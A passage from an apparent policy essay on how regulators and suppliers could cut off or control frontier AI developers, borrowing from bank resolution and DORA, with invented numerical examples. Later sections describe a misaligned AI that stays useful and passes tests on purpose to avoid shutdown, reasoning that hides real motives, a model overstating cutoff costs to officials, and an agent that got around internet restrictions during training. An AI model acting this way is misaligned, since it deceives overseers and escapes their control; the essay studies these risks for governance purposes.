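Banks on the list also face closer supervision and must prepare for their own failure, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). They need enough "total loss-absorbing capacity", meaning capital plus long-term debt that regulators can write off or convert into shares. The international minimum is 18% of risk-weighted assets or 6.75% of total exposures, whichever is higher, though Chinese banks have longer to reach it. Chinese banks issued 476 billion yuan (roughly $70 billion) of bonds for this purpose in the first eleven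 months of 2026, according to Caixin's *五家中资银行G-SIBs档位不变 年内TLAC债券已发行4760亿元* (2026).

A bank might have €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, €50 billion of capital and €40 billion of these bonds. If it loses €60 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bondholders lose €10 billion. Regulators turn the other €30 billion of bonds into shares, so the bondholders now own the bank. It can open the next morning with its depositors' money intact and without a government bailout.

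Dealing with a failing bank over a weekend also takes advance planning. A resolution plan identifies the services that must continue, the staff and computer systems they need, and the parts of the bank that could be sold or closed. Supervisors from the main countries where the bank operates review the plan regularly.

### What happened to the plans in 2023

Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list, and the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for it. At the end of 2022 its core capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. But clients had withdrawn about 110 billion francs in the last three months of that year, and in March 2023 they were withdrawing money too fast for the bank to survive.

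The Swiss government didn't use the plan. It arranged for UBS, the country's other giant bank, to buy Credit Suisse, and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. The central bank also provided very large loans. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. The FSB concluded in a review later that year that the plan would have been a workable alternative.

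Some investors did take losses. The regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, although a Swiss court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off was unlawful.

A firm can get emergency help without having been on any list. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small for the global list. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The American government protected all its deposits, including the large majority above the $250,000 insurance limit, because it feared the panic would spread.

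Credit Suisse suggests that having a plan may not make officials willing to stop an AI developer. The Swiss authorities had legal powers, loss-absorbing bonds and years of preparation, but they still chose the option that seemed less disruptive that weekend, which left Switzerland with one even larger bank. The FSB's *Press Releases* include a progress report with plans for more work in 2026 to make resolution frameworks operational, so regulators evidently don't think they have solved the problem.

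### Critical technology providers in the EU and Britain

A bank can have plenty of capital and still be unable to process payments because its cloud provider is down. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with this kind of failure. Outside providers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under the law (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

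DORA requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies to keep a register of their technology contracts and prepare exit plans for services that support critical functions. Their contracts for those services must include a transition period in which the provider continues the service while the customer moves elsewhere.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which providers are critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). One of the three then becomes each critical provider's "Lead Overseer", according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Britain created a separate system by law in 2023.

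| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Main test | Effect of a failure, importance of the customers, their reliance on the provider for critical work, and how hard it is to replace | Whether a failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| Strongest power | National regulators can make financial firms stop using the provider | Regulators can bar the provider from serving financial firms |
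| Designated so far | 19 companies in November 2025 | Designations still only expected in July 2026 |

The 19 companies on the EU's list provide everything from basic infrastructure to business and data services, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP and Bloomberg. Google and Microsoft also make AI models, but no company on the list is mainly an AI developer. At a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026, however, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

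The Lead Overseer can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. If the provider refuses to cooperate, it can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide sales each day for up to six months. That adds up to at most about 0.5% of a year's sales, or $300 million for a developer that sells $60 billion a year. Risk managers have questioned how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). The power to make banks stop using a provider is stronger, but it amounts to an output ban for one industry.

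### Another meaning of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but mainly for the dangers posed by highly capable models, such as serious harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has to test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

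A newly released model that could help people make biological weapons might have very few customers. It would pose a systemic risk under the AI Act, but its disappearance would barely affect the economy. A much weaker model might check every payment at 50 banks, and they would all be in trouble if it stopped. The two meanings of systemic risk overlap a little, because a model's reach, including how many businesses use it, also counts under the AI Act.

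In the decision rule, the AI Act's meaning concerns the chance and size of the harm (*q* and *D*), while bank and cloud regulators focus mostly on the cost of a stop (*C*). *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby 2026) similarly distinguishes trustworthy AI from resilient services. A bank's AI can be accurate, fair and well documented even if the bank has no way of operating without it. Shelby thinks the problem persists partly because different departments handle the two questions and rarely share their records.

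The two kinds of regulator could also want opposite things from the same developer. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, while a financial supervisor wants the banks that use the model to keep running. The Commission would find it much easier to order a withdrawal if the financial supervisor had already made the banks test a replacement.

### Scoring an AI developer

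Applying the Basel method to AI requires new indicators and a choice of what to compare a developer with. Comparing it only with other AI developers doesn't work. If there were six developers of equal size, each would have a sixth of the total and score 1,667 for size, almost 13 times the cutoff for banks. All six would qualify as systemically important, even if the economy could easily do without all of them.

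The example below therefore compares an invented developer with wider totals, using invented shares and one possible set of indicators. The last column shows what happens if the developer's rivals fall so far behind that many more customers can't replace it.

| Category | Indicator | Share | Score | Score if rivals fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Sales, out of all business spending on technology | 1% | 100 | 100 |
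| Cross-border activity | Foreign sales, out of all technology services sold abroad | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Debts and purchase commitments, out of the technology industry's total | 4% | 400 | 400 |
| Substitutability | Essential services that couldn't manage a week without it | 0.5%, rising to 6% | 50 | 500 (capped from 600) |
| Complexity | Automated business processes that use several of its agents | 1% | 100 | 100 |
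| Overall | | | 170 | 260 |

The developer would be on the list in both cases, but the first score is misleading. Nearly half of it comes from the developer's debts and commitments, and during a chip shortage its suppliers could replace much of that business. Without the interconnectedness score, the developer would get only 90 and wouldn't qualify.

The second score is misleading in the other direction, because it has gone up by only about half while the number of essential services that can't do without the developer has risen twelvefold. The cap also means that a developer that scored zero in every other category could get at most 100 overall, which is below the threshold, however irreplaceable it was. A regulator who wanted to estimate how much would be lost by cutting off a developer should probably remove the cap and give substitutability much more weight.

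Shelby proposes classifying each use of AI separately, by how critical it is and how the firm could manage without it. A use is "substitutable" if another model could do the job, "degradable" if people or simpler software could do it less well, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank uses a chatbot to answer customers but keeps a staffed call centre, so the use is degradable. In another, a bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and scraps the old system. This critical use is irreducible if nothing else can do the job.

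This classification is more useful than a single score for planning a cutoff, because it identifies the customers who need help first. But it doesn't measure the total damage across the economy. Shelby also recommends assessing each developer as a whole, since a bank may depend on one developer for several jobs that each seem minor.

### Which bank measures would help

Capital requirements would do little for an AI developer's customers in a cutoff. A developer with $100 billion in the bank could survive a fall in sales for longer, but it still couldn't run a model without chips. Anthropic was growing fast in June 2026 and still had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours.

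Extra capital would be more useful at the companies that borrow to build data centres. The builder described earlier had $8 billion of debt on $10 billion of chips, so the chips could lose only a fifth of their value before its lenders lost any money. If regulators had limited the debt to $5 billion, the chips could lose half their value first. A cutoff would then be less likely to damage lenders and, through them, other builders.

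Insurance has much the same limitation as capital. Trout recommends making developers buy cover for catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer they own together. The insurer would have a reason to inspect them and could charge more for risky projects. This might prevent some harm, but it wouldn't give customers another model when theirs stopped. An insurer owned by the developers might also be reluctant to refuse cover to its biggest member.

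A resolution plan could do much more if it kept the developer's existing models running while training stopped. It would have to list the essential services that use these models, the number of chips the models need and the staff who could run them. A trustee might hold copies of the models in case the developer refused to help. Somebody would also have to pay for electricity, rent and wages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cutoff would cost a government $200 billion, *D* is $2 trillion, and the cutoff would remove half the risk. A resolution plan would reduce the cost to $90 billion. But the chips that stay on for customers could also be used for secret training, so with the plan, the cutoff may remove less than half the risk.

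| | Cost of cutoff | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | $200 billion | 50% | 20% |
| Plan with good monitoring | $90 billion | 45% | 10% |
| Plan with poor monitoring | $90 billion | 20% | 22.5% |

The plan halves the break-even probability if monitoring is good, but if monitoring is poor, the government would need slightly stronger evidence than it would without a plan. A plan like this also wouldn't help if the models already in use were dangerous, because it would keep them running.

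### Exit plans that work

Customers can also prepare to do without the developer. Shelby recommends that they connect to models through software that lets them switch suppliers, and keep another way of doing the most important jobs. In Britain, financial firms already have to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept, for each important service and show that they can stay within it.

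A written plan may not be much use in an emergency. If the bank with the chatbot has dismissed most of its call-centre staff to save money, it won't have enough people to carry out its plan. Shelby therefore wants firms to practise using their fallbacks and keep enough trained people to operate them. That gives up some of the savings that made AI attractive, so firms will be tempted to neglect the fallbacks.

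Banks also need to check that a replacement model gives good answers. Most resilience tests check for outages, but a model can keep responding on time while its answers get worse. A bank that switches models in a hurry might have a working service that approves the wrong loans. Shelby suggests deciding beforehand how many mistakes would count as a failure.

Even well-tested plans can fail if many firms rely on the same backup. Suppose 100 banks all plan to move to the same rival developer, and each tests the switch on its own and passes. If the rival has spare computing for only 20 of them, the other 80 will have no service after a cutoff. A single bank can't see this problem, but a regulator that collects every bank's plan could. The regulator could then ask some banks to choose another supplier or keep an open-weight model in their own data centres.

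*EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that financial regulators are pressing clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to spread their risk by using more than one cloud provider. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers leave and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the switch. Under similar rules for AI, customers who switched would still have to adapt to a different model.

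### When resilience increases leverage

Applying these rules to AI could make a cutoff less damaging, and so make the threat of one more credible. Customers with tested substitutes would lose less and have less reason to lobby against a cutoff. If builders had more capital, fewer lenders would need help. A developer that knows this is more likely to take the threat seriously and accept safety inspections.

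But resilience rules could also protect the project from a cutoff. A regulator who wants an AI service to be reliable may tell the developer to use several clouds, keep spare chips and arrange backup power. These precautions are sensible against accidents, but they also mean more suppliers would have to refuse before the project stopped. In Emerson's terms, they reduce suppliers' power over the developer by making it less dependent on them, whereas rules that help customers manage without the developer reduce its power over those customers.

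Rules meant to preserve leverage should focus on customers and the essential services that use existing models. They could require backup computing for those services but keep it out of the developer's control. DORA wasn't designed to distinguish between these users and the developer, and its overseers would probably welcome a developer whose work no single supplier could interrupt.

The overseers might also oppose a cutoff that another part of the government wanted, because their job is to prevent disruption. But they would have better information about what the cutoff would disrupt, and could use it to correct exaggerated claims from the developer and its customers.

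### Whether designation is a guarantee

Putting a firm on an official list may convince lenders that the government won't let it fail. They would then lend to it at lower rates, and it could grow more important. The Basel Committee warns that expected government support can distort competition.

The evidence from banks is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office tested 42 statistical models in *Large Bank Holding Companies: Expectations of Government Support* (2014). All of them found that large American banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones during the crisis in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half found that the large banks paid more. A 2021 evaluation by the Financial Stability Board found that big banks' advantage had shrunk since the crisis but hadn't disappeared everywhere.

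*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) examines the interest rates investors charged the largest American banks, adjusting for how close each bank was to insolvency. It estimates that investors thought a bailout much less likely after the collapse of Lehman Brothers than before it. This suggests that the rules introduced after the crisis persuaded lenders that they could lose money.

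These studies mostly compare banks or periods, so they don't isolate the effect of being put on a list. *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) came closer by studying banks' share prices around announcements about the new rules. It found that the rules reduced the value of the affected banks, but that officially naming the banks partly offset this, apparently because investors saw some benefit in being on the list.

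For AI, this suggests that a list alone would be risky. Banks on the FSB's list must issue debt that absorbs losses, which makes it easier to believe that lenders will bear the losses if a bank fails. DORA doesn't require this of critical providers. It doesn't promise them public money either, but the US government protected Silicon Valley Bank's largest depositors without having promised to.

Designation might also entrench the biggest developers. A company with thousands of staff can handle inspections and paperwork more easily than a new rival, and cautious banks may prefer a supplier that regulators have examined. But some financial firms have worked hard to escape designation. American regulators designated the lender GE Capital in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in 2014. GE sold most of its lending business and got the designation removed in 2016. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn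 its designation the same year.

An AI developer might respond in the same way if the burden were heavy enough. If its score depended mainly on how hard its models were to replace, it could lower the score by, for example, using common software standards and letting customers export the versions they had tuned. Customers would then lose less if they were cut off. If the score depended mainly on size, the developer might sell through other companies to look smaller.

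### Users outside finance

The EU and British rules also cover only a small part of the economy. Financial regulators can't make a hospital, a chip maker or an army test a replacement for its model. Within British finance, about three-quarters of firms were using AI, but large general-purpose models made up only about a sixth of their uses, according to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority cited by Shelby.

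Suppose a cutoff would cost customers $100 billion, with financial firms bearing $20 billion of that. If exit plans halved the financial firms' losses, the total would fall only to $90 billion. A government that wanted a much larger reduction would have to ask hospitals, power companies and public agencies for similar plans. It could start with its own departments, because it needs no new law to require tested substitutes when it buys AI.

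## Whether leverage falls as an AI project becomes more capable

The erosion claim, that withholders become less willing to cut off a project as it grows more capable, depends on four premises:

- A more capable project delivers more value to the parties that could cut it off.
- That extra value makes a cutoff more expensive for them.
- Substitutes don't improve as fast as the project does.
- The danger that withholders perceive grows more slowly than their cost of acting.

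Under the decision rule, a withholder does better by acting when *q* × *e* × *D* is greater than *C*. Dividing the expected benefit of a cutoff by its cost gives a ratio:

$$M = \frac{q \times e \times D}{C}$$

A threat to cut the project off is credible if *M* is above 1. Growing capability can change all four terms, and *M* rises only if the top of the fraction grows by a larger factor than the bottom. If *C* grows tenfold, *D* grows fivefold and *e* stays the same, the withholder's estimate of *q* has to double to keep *M* unchanged.

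The four premises leave out *e*, the share of the risk that a cutoff would remove, and *e* can also rise with capability. If several projects are about equally capable, stopping one may remove little of the risk, because the others will soon build the same thing. Stopping a project that is far ahead removes more, at least until the others catch up. So leverage might not fall even if all four premises are true.

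### Three ways the numbers could move

Suppose a host government is considering a one-year cutoff of a project whose services are worth $20 billion a year to the country. A few years later the services are worth $1 trillion a year, and the worst harm the project could do has grown from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The table compares the starting point with three possible outcomes. (All the numbers are invented.)

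| | Starting point | Close rivals | One clear leader | Leader whose danger is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of services, *V* | $20 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Share that rivals can replace, *a* | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Lost services | $2 billion | $100 billion | $700 billion | $700 billion |
| Lost taxes and political costs | $8 billion | $20 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
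| Total cost, *C* | $10 billion | $120 billion | $750 billion | $750 billion |
| Possible harm, *D* | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Share of risk removed, *e* | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even probability | 2% | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Perceived probability, *q* | 4% | 8% | 8% | 45% |
| Benefit divided by cost, *M* | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |

When the project has close rivals, the government's leverage stays the same even as the project becomes 50 times as valuable. With one clear leader, leverage falls, and the government would keep the project supplied even though it thinks the danger has doubled. If an alarming incident then raises its estimate of the danger to 45%, the government has more leverage than it had at the start.

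The outcome depends mainly on whether the expected harm that a cutoff would prevent grows faster than the value that nobody else could replace. The clear leader's total value matters less. At a perceived probability of 8%, cutting off that leader would bring an expected benefit of $400 billion. The government would therefore act if it could replace more than 65% of the services instead of 30%, because its losses would then be less than $400 billion.

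The last column assumes the incident happens early enough for a cutoff to work. If the project had already stockpiled chips, or its AI had copied itself to computers elsewhere, *e* might be only 10%. The break-even probability would then be 75%, and a government that estimated the danger at 45% wouldn't act.

### How far the value is replaceable

Events in 2026 support the premises about value better than the one about substitutes. Anthropic's sales rose quickly between June and the third quarter, and its suppliers' exposure to it grew too. But when the government forced it to withdraw its best models in June, most customers could switch to something nearly as good, and the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months. So far, the frontier looks more like the case with close rivals than the one with a clear leader.

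The best argument that this leverage won't last comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any sudden takeover by AI. According to the paper, governments look after their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI systems did most of that work, much of the tax would come from AI profits instead, and governments would have more reason to protect those profits. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to look after their citizens.

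They expect the pressure to adopt AI to grow as the technology improves. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind one that hands more of the work to machines. This can happen even if neither the companies nor the governments want less human control.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning skills they expect AI to take over. For example, if medical students expect AI to read X-rays, fewer will train as radiologists, perhaps years before the AI is good enough. A hospital that later lost the AI would have few radiologists to replace it. The hospital's loss would grow even if the AI never improved, because *a* would fall while *V* stayed the same.

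Governments might respond to lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying the money to citizens. That would be fairer than leaving the gains with shareholders, but it would also make a cutoff harder. If half the country lived on payments funded by AI profits, a government that stopped the leading projects would have to find the money elsewhere or cut people's incomes.

Like today's tax revenue, this dependence protects the whole AI industry much more than it protects one developer out of five. It is therefore a better reason to expect leverage over the industry to erode, or leverage over a project that had become most of the industry, than to expect leverage over one of five developers to erode.

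*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. A cutoff would interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why nobody might impose one. Economic power can buy political influence, and the pressures on companies, culture and governments reinforce each other. But these incentives grow over time, and a government might act before they become overwhelming.

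### Whether withholders notice the danger

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) explained why perceived danger might lag behind real danger. In his scenario, AI systems get very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or reported crime, while what people want is gradually neglected. People really do get richer for a while, so well-informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states "put on the brakes", but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

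Christiano also thinks people may not manage to respond until they get a clear warning shot, meaning a failure bad enough to frighten them but one they can recover from. Precautions are expensive, and nobody can say exactly how large the risk is. He adds that if developers are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to learn from before a very large one.

His prediction only partly fits 2026, because there were plenty of warnings. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI's tests hadn't caught these failures, so the company suspended access to the model. In August, Sam Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). On 30 November, he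 and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

So people did perceive more danger as capability grew, at least inside the companies and in Congress. It is less clear that suppliers did. As far as the public record shows, no major supplier stopped selling to OpenAI over these incidents. This is only weak evidence that leverage eroded, because each supplier may have expected others to fill the order.

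The warnings also differ from the kind that would move a government in the table from 8% to 45%. Most happened inside a company, which then described them in its own words and announced the problem and a fix together. An official reading such an announcement might reasonably conclude either that the company was dangerous or that it was handling the danger well.

### AI that makes itself useful in order to keep running

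The project's value and its danger, which the discussion so far has treated as separate, may be linked if the AI is misaligned and understands its situation. Being turned off would make almost any goal harder for the AI to achieve, so it has a reason to be helpful and harmless while people can still turn it off. This behaviour might be called strategic usefulness.

Christiano argues that training keeps whatever scores well, and that an influence-seeking system will score well if good behaviour is the best way to gain influence. Early on, he expects such systems to gain influence mostly "by making themselves useful and looking as innocuous as possible". They might earn money for their owners or give advice good enough that people keep asking for it. They would stop cooperating only once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

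Strategic usefulness raises *C* in the decision rule because withholders would lose more. It also lowers *q* because the system gives them no reason to worry, even though the true danger doesn't fall.

Good test results can also mislead a withholder. Suppose a government thinks that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model would eventually cause serious harm. It runs three independent tests, and an aligned model passes each one 99% of the time. The model passes all three.

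| How often a misaligned model passes each test | Chance of misalignment after three passes |
|---|---|
| 50%, because it doesn't hide its aims | 1.4% |
| 95%, because it behaves well on purpose | 8.9% |

If the break-even probability is 4%, as in the case with close rivals, a government that assumes the first row will keep the project supplied and one that assumes the second row will cut it off, even though both have seen the same results. Testing helps much more if the model can't detect that it is being tested, or if the tests measure something the model can't easily control.

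Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to look for hidden aims, and OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on it. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI said it had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning.

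The problem would be worse if the withholder, such as a government, asked the project's own AI what a cutoff would cost or how dangerous the project is. A misaligned model could overstate the cost, and officials who had come to rely on it might not be able to check its estimate. Christiano makes a related point about automated defences, which have the same weakness if they are built from the kind of AI they are supposed to catch.

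Nobody knows how common strategic usefulness would be. Christiano considered it "very plausible" that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, and less likely that it would do so almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it. He also suggested, more optimistically, that because developers change their models gradually, they might get systems that do roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake it. An aligned model would also be useful, so a project's usefulness isn't itself a sign of danger, but it isn't much reassurance either.

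### Capability also attracts control

Governments pay more attention to a project as it becomes more capable, and the June order shows that alarm about a model's abilities can lead to action within days. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the most detailed argument for expecting American authorities to stay in charge. It considers what would happen if a frontier AI company tried to escape political pressure by moving abroad.

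The president could block the move without asking Congress. Export rules treat taking advanced chips out of the country as an export, even if nobody sells them. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president could also freeze transactions with foreigners, including transfers of money and models. A frontier company couldn't leave secretly, because it would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time.

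The company could abandon its American chips and start again elsewhere, but Redwood thinks it would lose its position unless it was already extremely far ahead. The US government could press chip makers not to supply the company by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Large international banks would avoid it because they need to do business in the United States. The company would also lose most of its American data centres, and it couldn't legally take its models with it.

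Redwood expects the political will to block a departure to increase as AI becomes more important to national security. If so, the project's outside option gets worse as capability grows, and this part of the government's leverage increases. Threatening to leave gives the project little bargaining power if everyone knows the government would prevent it.

But the government would block the company's move in order to keep the project's profits, tax revenue and military usefulness at home, so it would lose almost nothing by acting and might even gain. Stopping the company's work would give up those same benefits. Redwood itself uses this reasoning to explain why Washington has been more relaxed about exporting chips. Chip exports earn money for American companies, whereas letting a leading developer leave would hand profits to another country for little in return.

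There is therefore stronger evidence for control than for restraint. As a project becomes more capable, the host government may be more willing to inspect it, direct it or keep it from leaving, and less willing to do without it. Redwood notes that outright nationalisation would be legally much harder than blocking a departure, because a president generally needs authorisation from Congress to seize private property. The government would probably restrict the project's movement before nationalising it.

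### What OpenAI's pauses cost

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own most advanced work at least twice, and these pauses are the nearest thing to a test of how disruptive a short stop would be. The August pause followed an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. After that, the largest planned run stayed on hold, along with many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new security rules.

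In September an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models (IANS, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). OpenAI later said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

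OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company also argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

People outside OpenAI probably lost much less. The August pause applied to models that customers didn't have yet, so they lost no service. If OpenAI's cloud contracts set minimum payments, as Anthropic's do, its suppliers still received money. People who withhold what a project needs can therefore lose little from a few weeks' stop in training, even if the project is very valuable to them.

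This matters most for the clear leader in the table. A full cutoff of that project cost the government $750 billion and wasn't worthwhile at a perceived probability of 8%. Suppose that stopping only the training of new models for a year would cost $60 billion and remove 30% of the risk. The break-even probability would then be 2%, well below the perceived 8%, so the government would have good reason to act. Leverage also erodes much less with this kind of stop, because customers keep the services they already depend on.

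The cost would rise with time, though. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, but after a full year without a new model, customers would be missing improvements they had planned around, and investors might stop paying for data centres. Somebody would also have to check that the project wasn't training in secret, just as somebody has to check a resolution plan.

OpenAI chose the timing and scope of its pauses and could end them when it liked, so they are weak evidence of whether an outsider could have forced one. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases, but that "neither is stopping". Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that the company had seen itself. An outsider deciding whether to cut off a project would usually learn about such an incident later and in less detail.

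Anthropic has since delayed work without waiting for an incident. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. These delays suggest that a rich project can tolerate a short stop even during a race. A supplier that made such a stop a condition of continued deliveries would be asking for something the project has already done voluntarily.

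### Keeping the best model inside the company

A project doesn't have to sell its most capable model. On 24 November Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that their strongest unreleased models were too dangerous to release (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some of the report's more than two dozen sources said the models were hard, or even impossible, to contain during internal tests. Faisal (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*) reported that staff were debating whether to use future models only inside the company, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

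If a company keeps its best model to itself, its customers never come to depend on that model. They use an older or weaker one, which rivals can probably match. That removes one of the main reasons to expect leverage over the project to fall as it becomes more capable. But outsiders see less of what the best model can do, so they may underestimate the danger.

Suppose the clear leader sells only a model worth $300 billion a year to the country, and rivals could replace 90% of that value. A cutoff would cost $80 billion, made up of $30 billion in lost services and $50 billion in other costs. If the cutoff would still remove half of a $10 trillion risk, the break-even probability is 1.6%, compared with 15% when everyone used the best model.

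| Who is estimating the danger | Estimate | Worth cutting off? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who know only the public model | 1% | No |
| Outsiders who know what the internal model can do | 8% | Yes |
| Worried staff | 30% | Yes |

The government in this example would lose little by acting but doesn't know that it should. Information is far more useful here than it was when the leader sold its best model, because even an estimate of 8% wasn't enough to justify a cutoff then. Leaks can provide some of this information, as the Axios report did, but rules that require developers to report on internal models would be more reliable.

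Companies' own rules often focus on released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. The failures OpenAI found in July show why internal use matters, because staff discovered them while using the model rather than in testing beforehand.

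Even when a model is kept internal, some of the parties able to cut off the project may still come to depend on it. The host government might get private access, as Anthropic promised Washington in June for models that matter to national security. Military and intelligence agencies could then rely heavily on a model that customers and foreign governments had never seen. The host government would be best able to stop the project but would lose the most by doing so, and the customers and foreign governments with less to lose wouldn't know enough about the model to object.

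The company would still need a lot of computing power. A model it doesn't sell brings in no direct revenue, so the company would have to pay for the model with revenue from older products or investors' money, which could make it more dependent on its suppliers and lenders. However, it might use the model to improve its own research. If it then released a product far better than anything its rivals had, customers could lose almost all their good substitutes within a few months.

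### If the project sells faster growth

Most services are worth a roughly fixed amount to a customer each year. Access to very capable AI might instead determine how fast a country's economy grows, in which case a cutoff could permanently affect the country's position. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines an extreme case. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and says most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

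The argument begins with AI and robots that can do all kinds of work. An economy can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, and so on. If this makes the growth rate proportional to the size of the economy, output follows

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Under this equation, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. A country that starts slightly ahead pulls further and further away, until in theory it produces nearly everything. (The equation reaches infinity after a finite time, so it can only describe growth for a while.)

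Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with each other and not with it, together they would grow faster than the United States. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States could conceivably reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to around 70%.

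Suppose two countries each produce $10 trillion a year and both supply parts to the leading AI project. A country's output doubles each year with access to the project's AI and stays the same without it. If both countries refuse to supply the project and it stops, each loses a year of growth, but they remain equal. If only one refuses, and the project finds another source and bans that country from its services for a year, that country still produces $10 trillion while the other produces $20 trillion. Its share of their combined output falls from half to a third. That share stays at a third even if both countries double their output every year afterwards, and it keeps falling if larger economies grow faster.

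A failed cutoff would therefore be much worse for the withholder than a successful one. Countries would be reluctant to act alone, and a project that could choose which of them grew fastest would have great power over all of them. This is probably the worst case for leverage over the project, and ordinary sales or tax revenue figures would understate the problem.

Very fast growth can also make a successful cutoff easier to bear. If output doubles every year, a country that loses a year of growth returns to the same path one year late. Davidson argues similarly that a leading country might accept a sharp temporary loss from ending trade with others, because losing a few weeks or months of growth would matter little compared with gaining lasting dominance. Governments that wanted to prevent a catastrophe could reason the same way about a joint pause.

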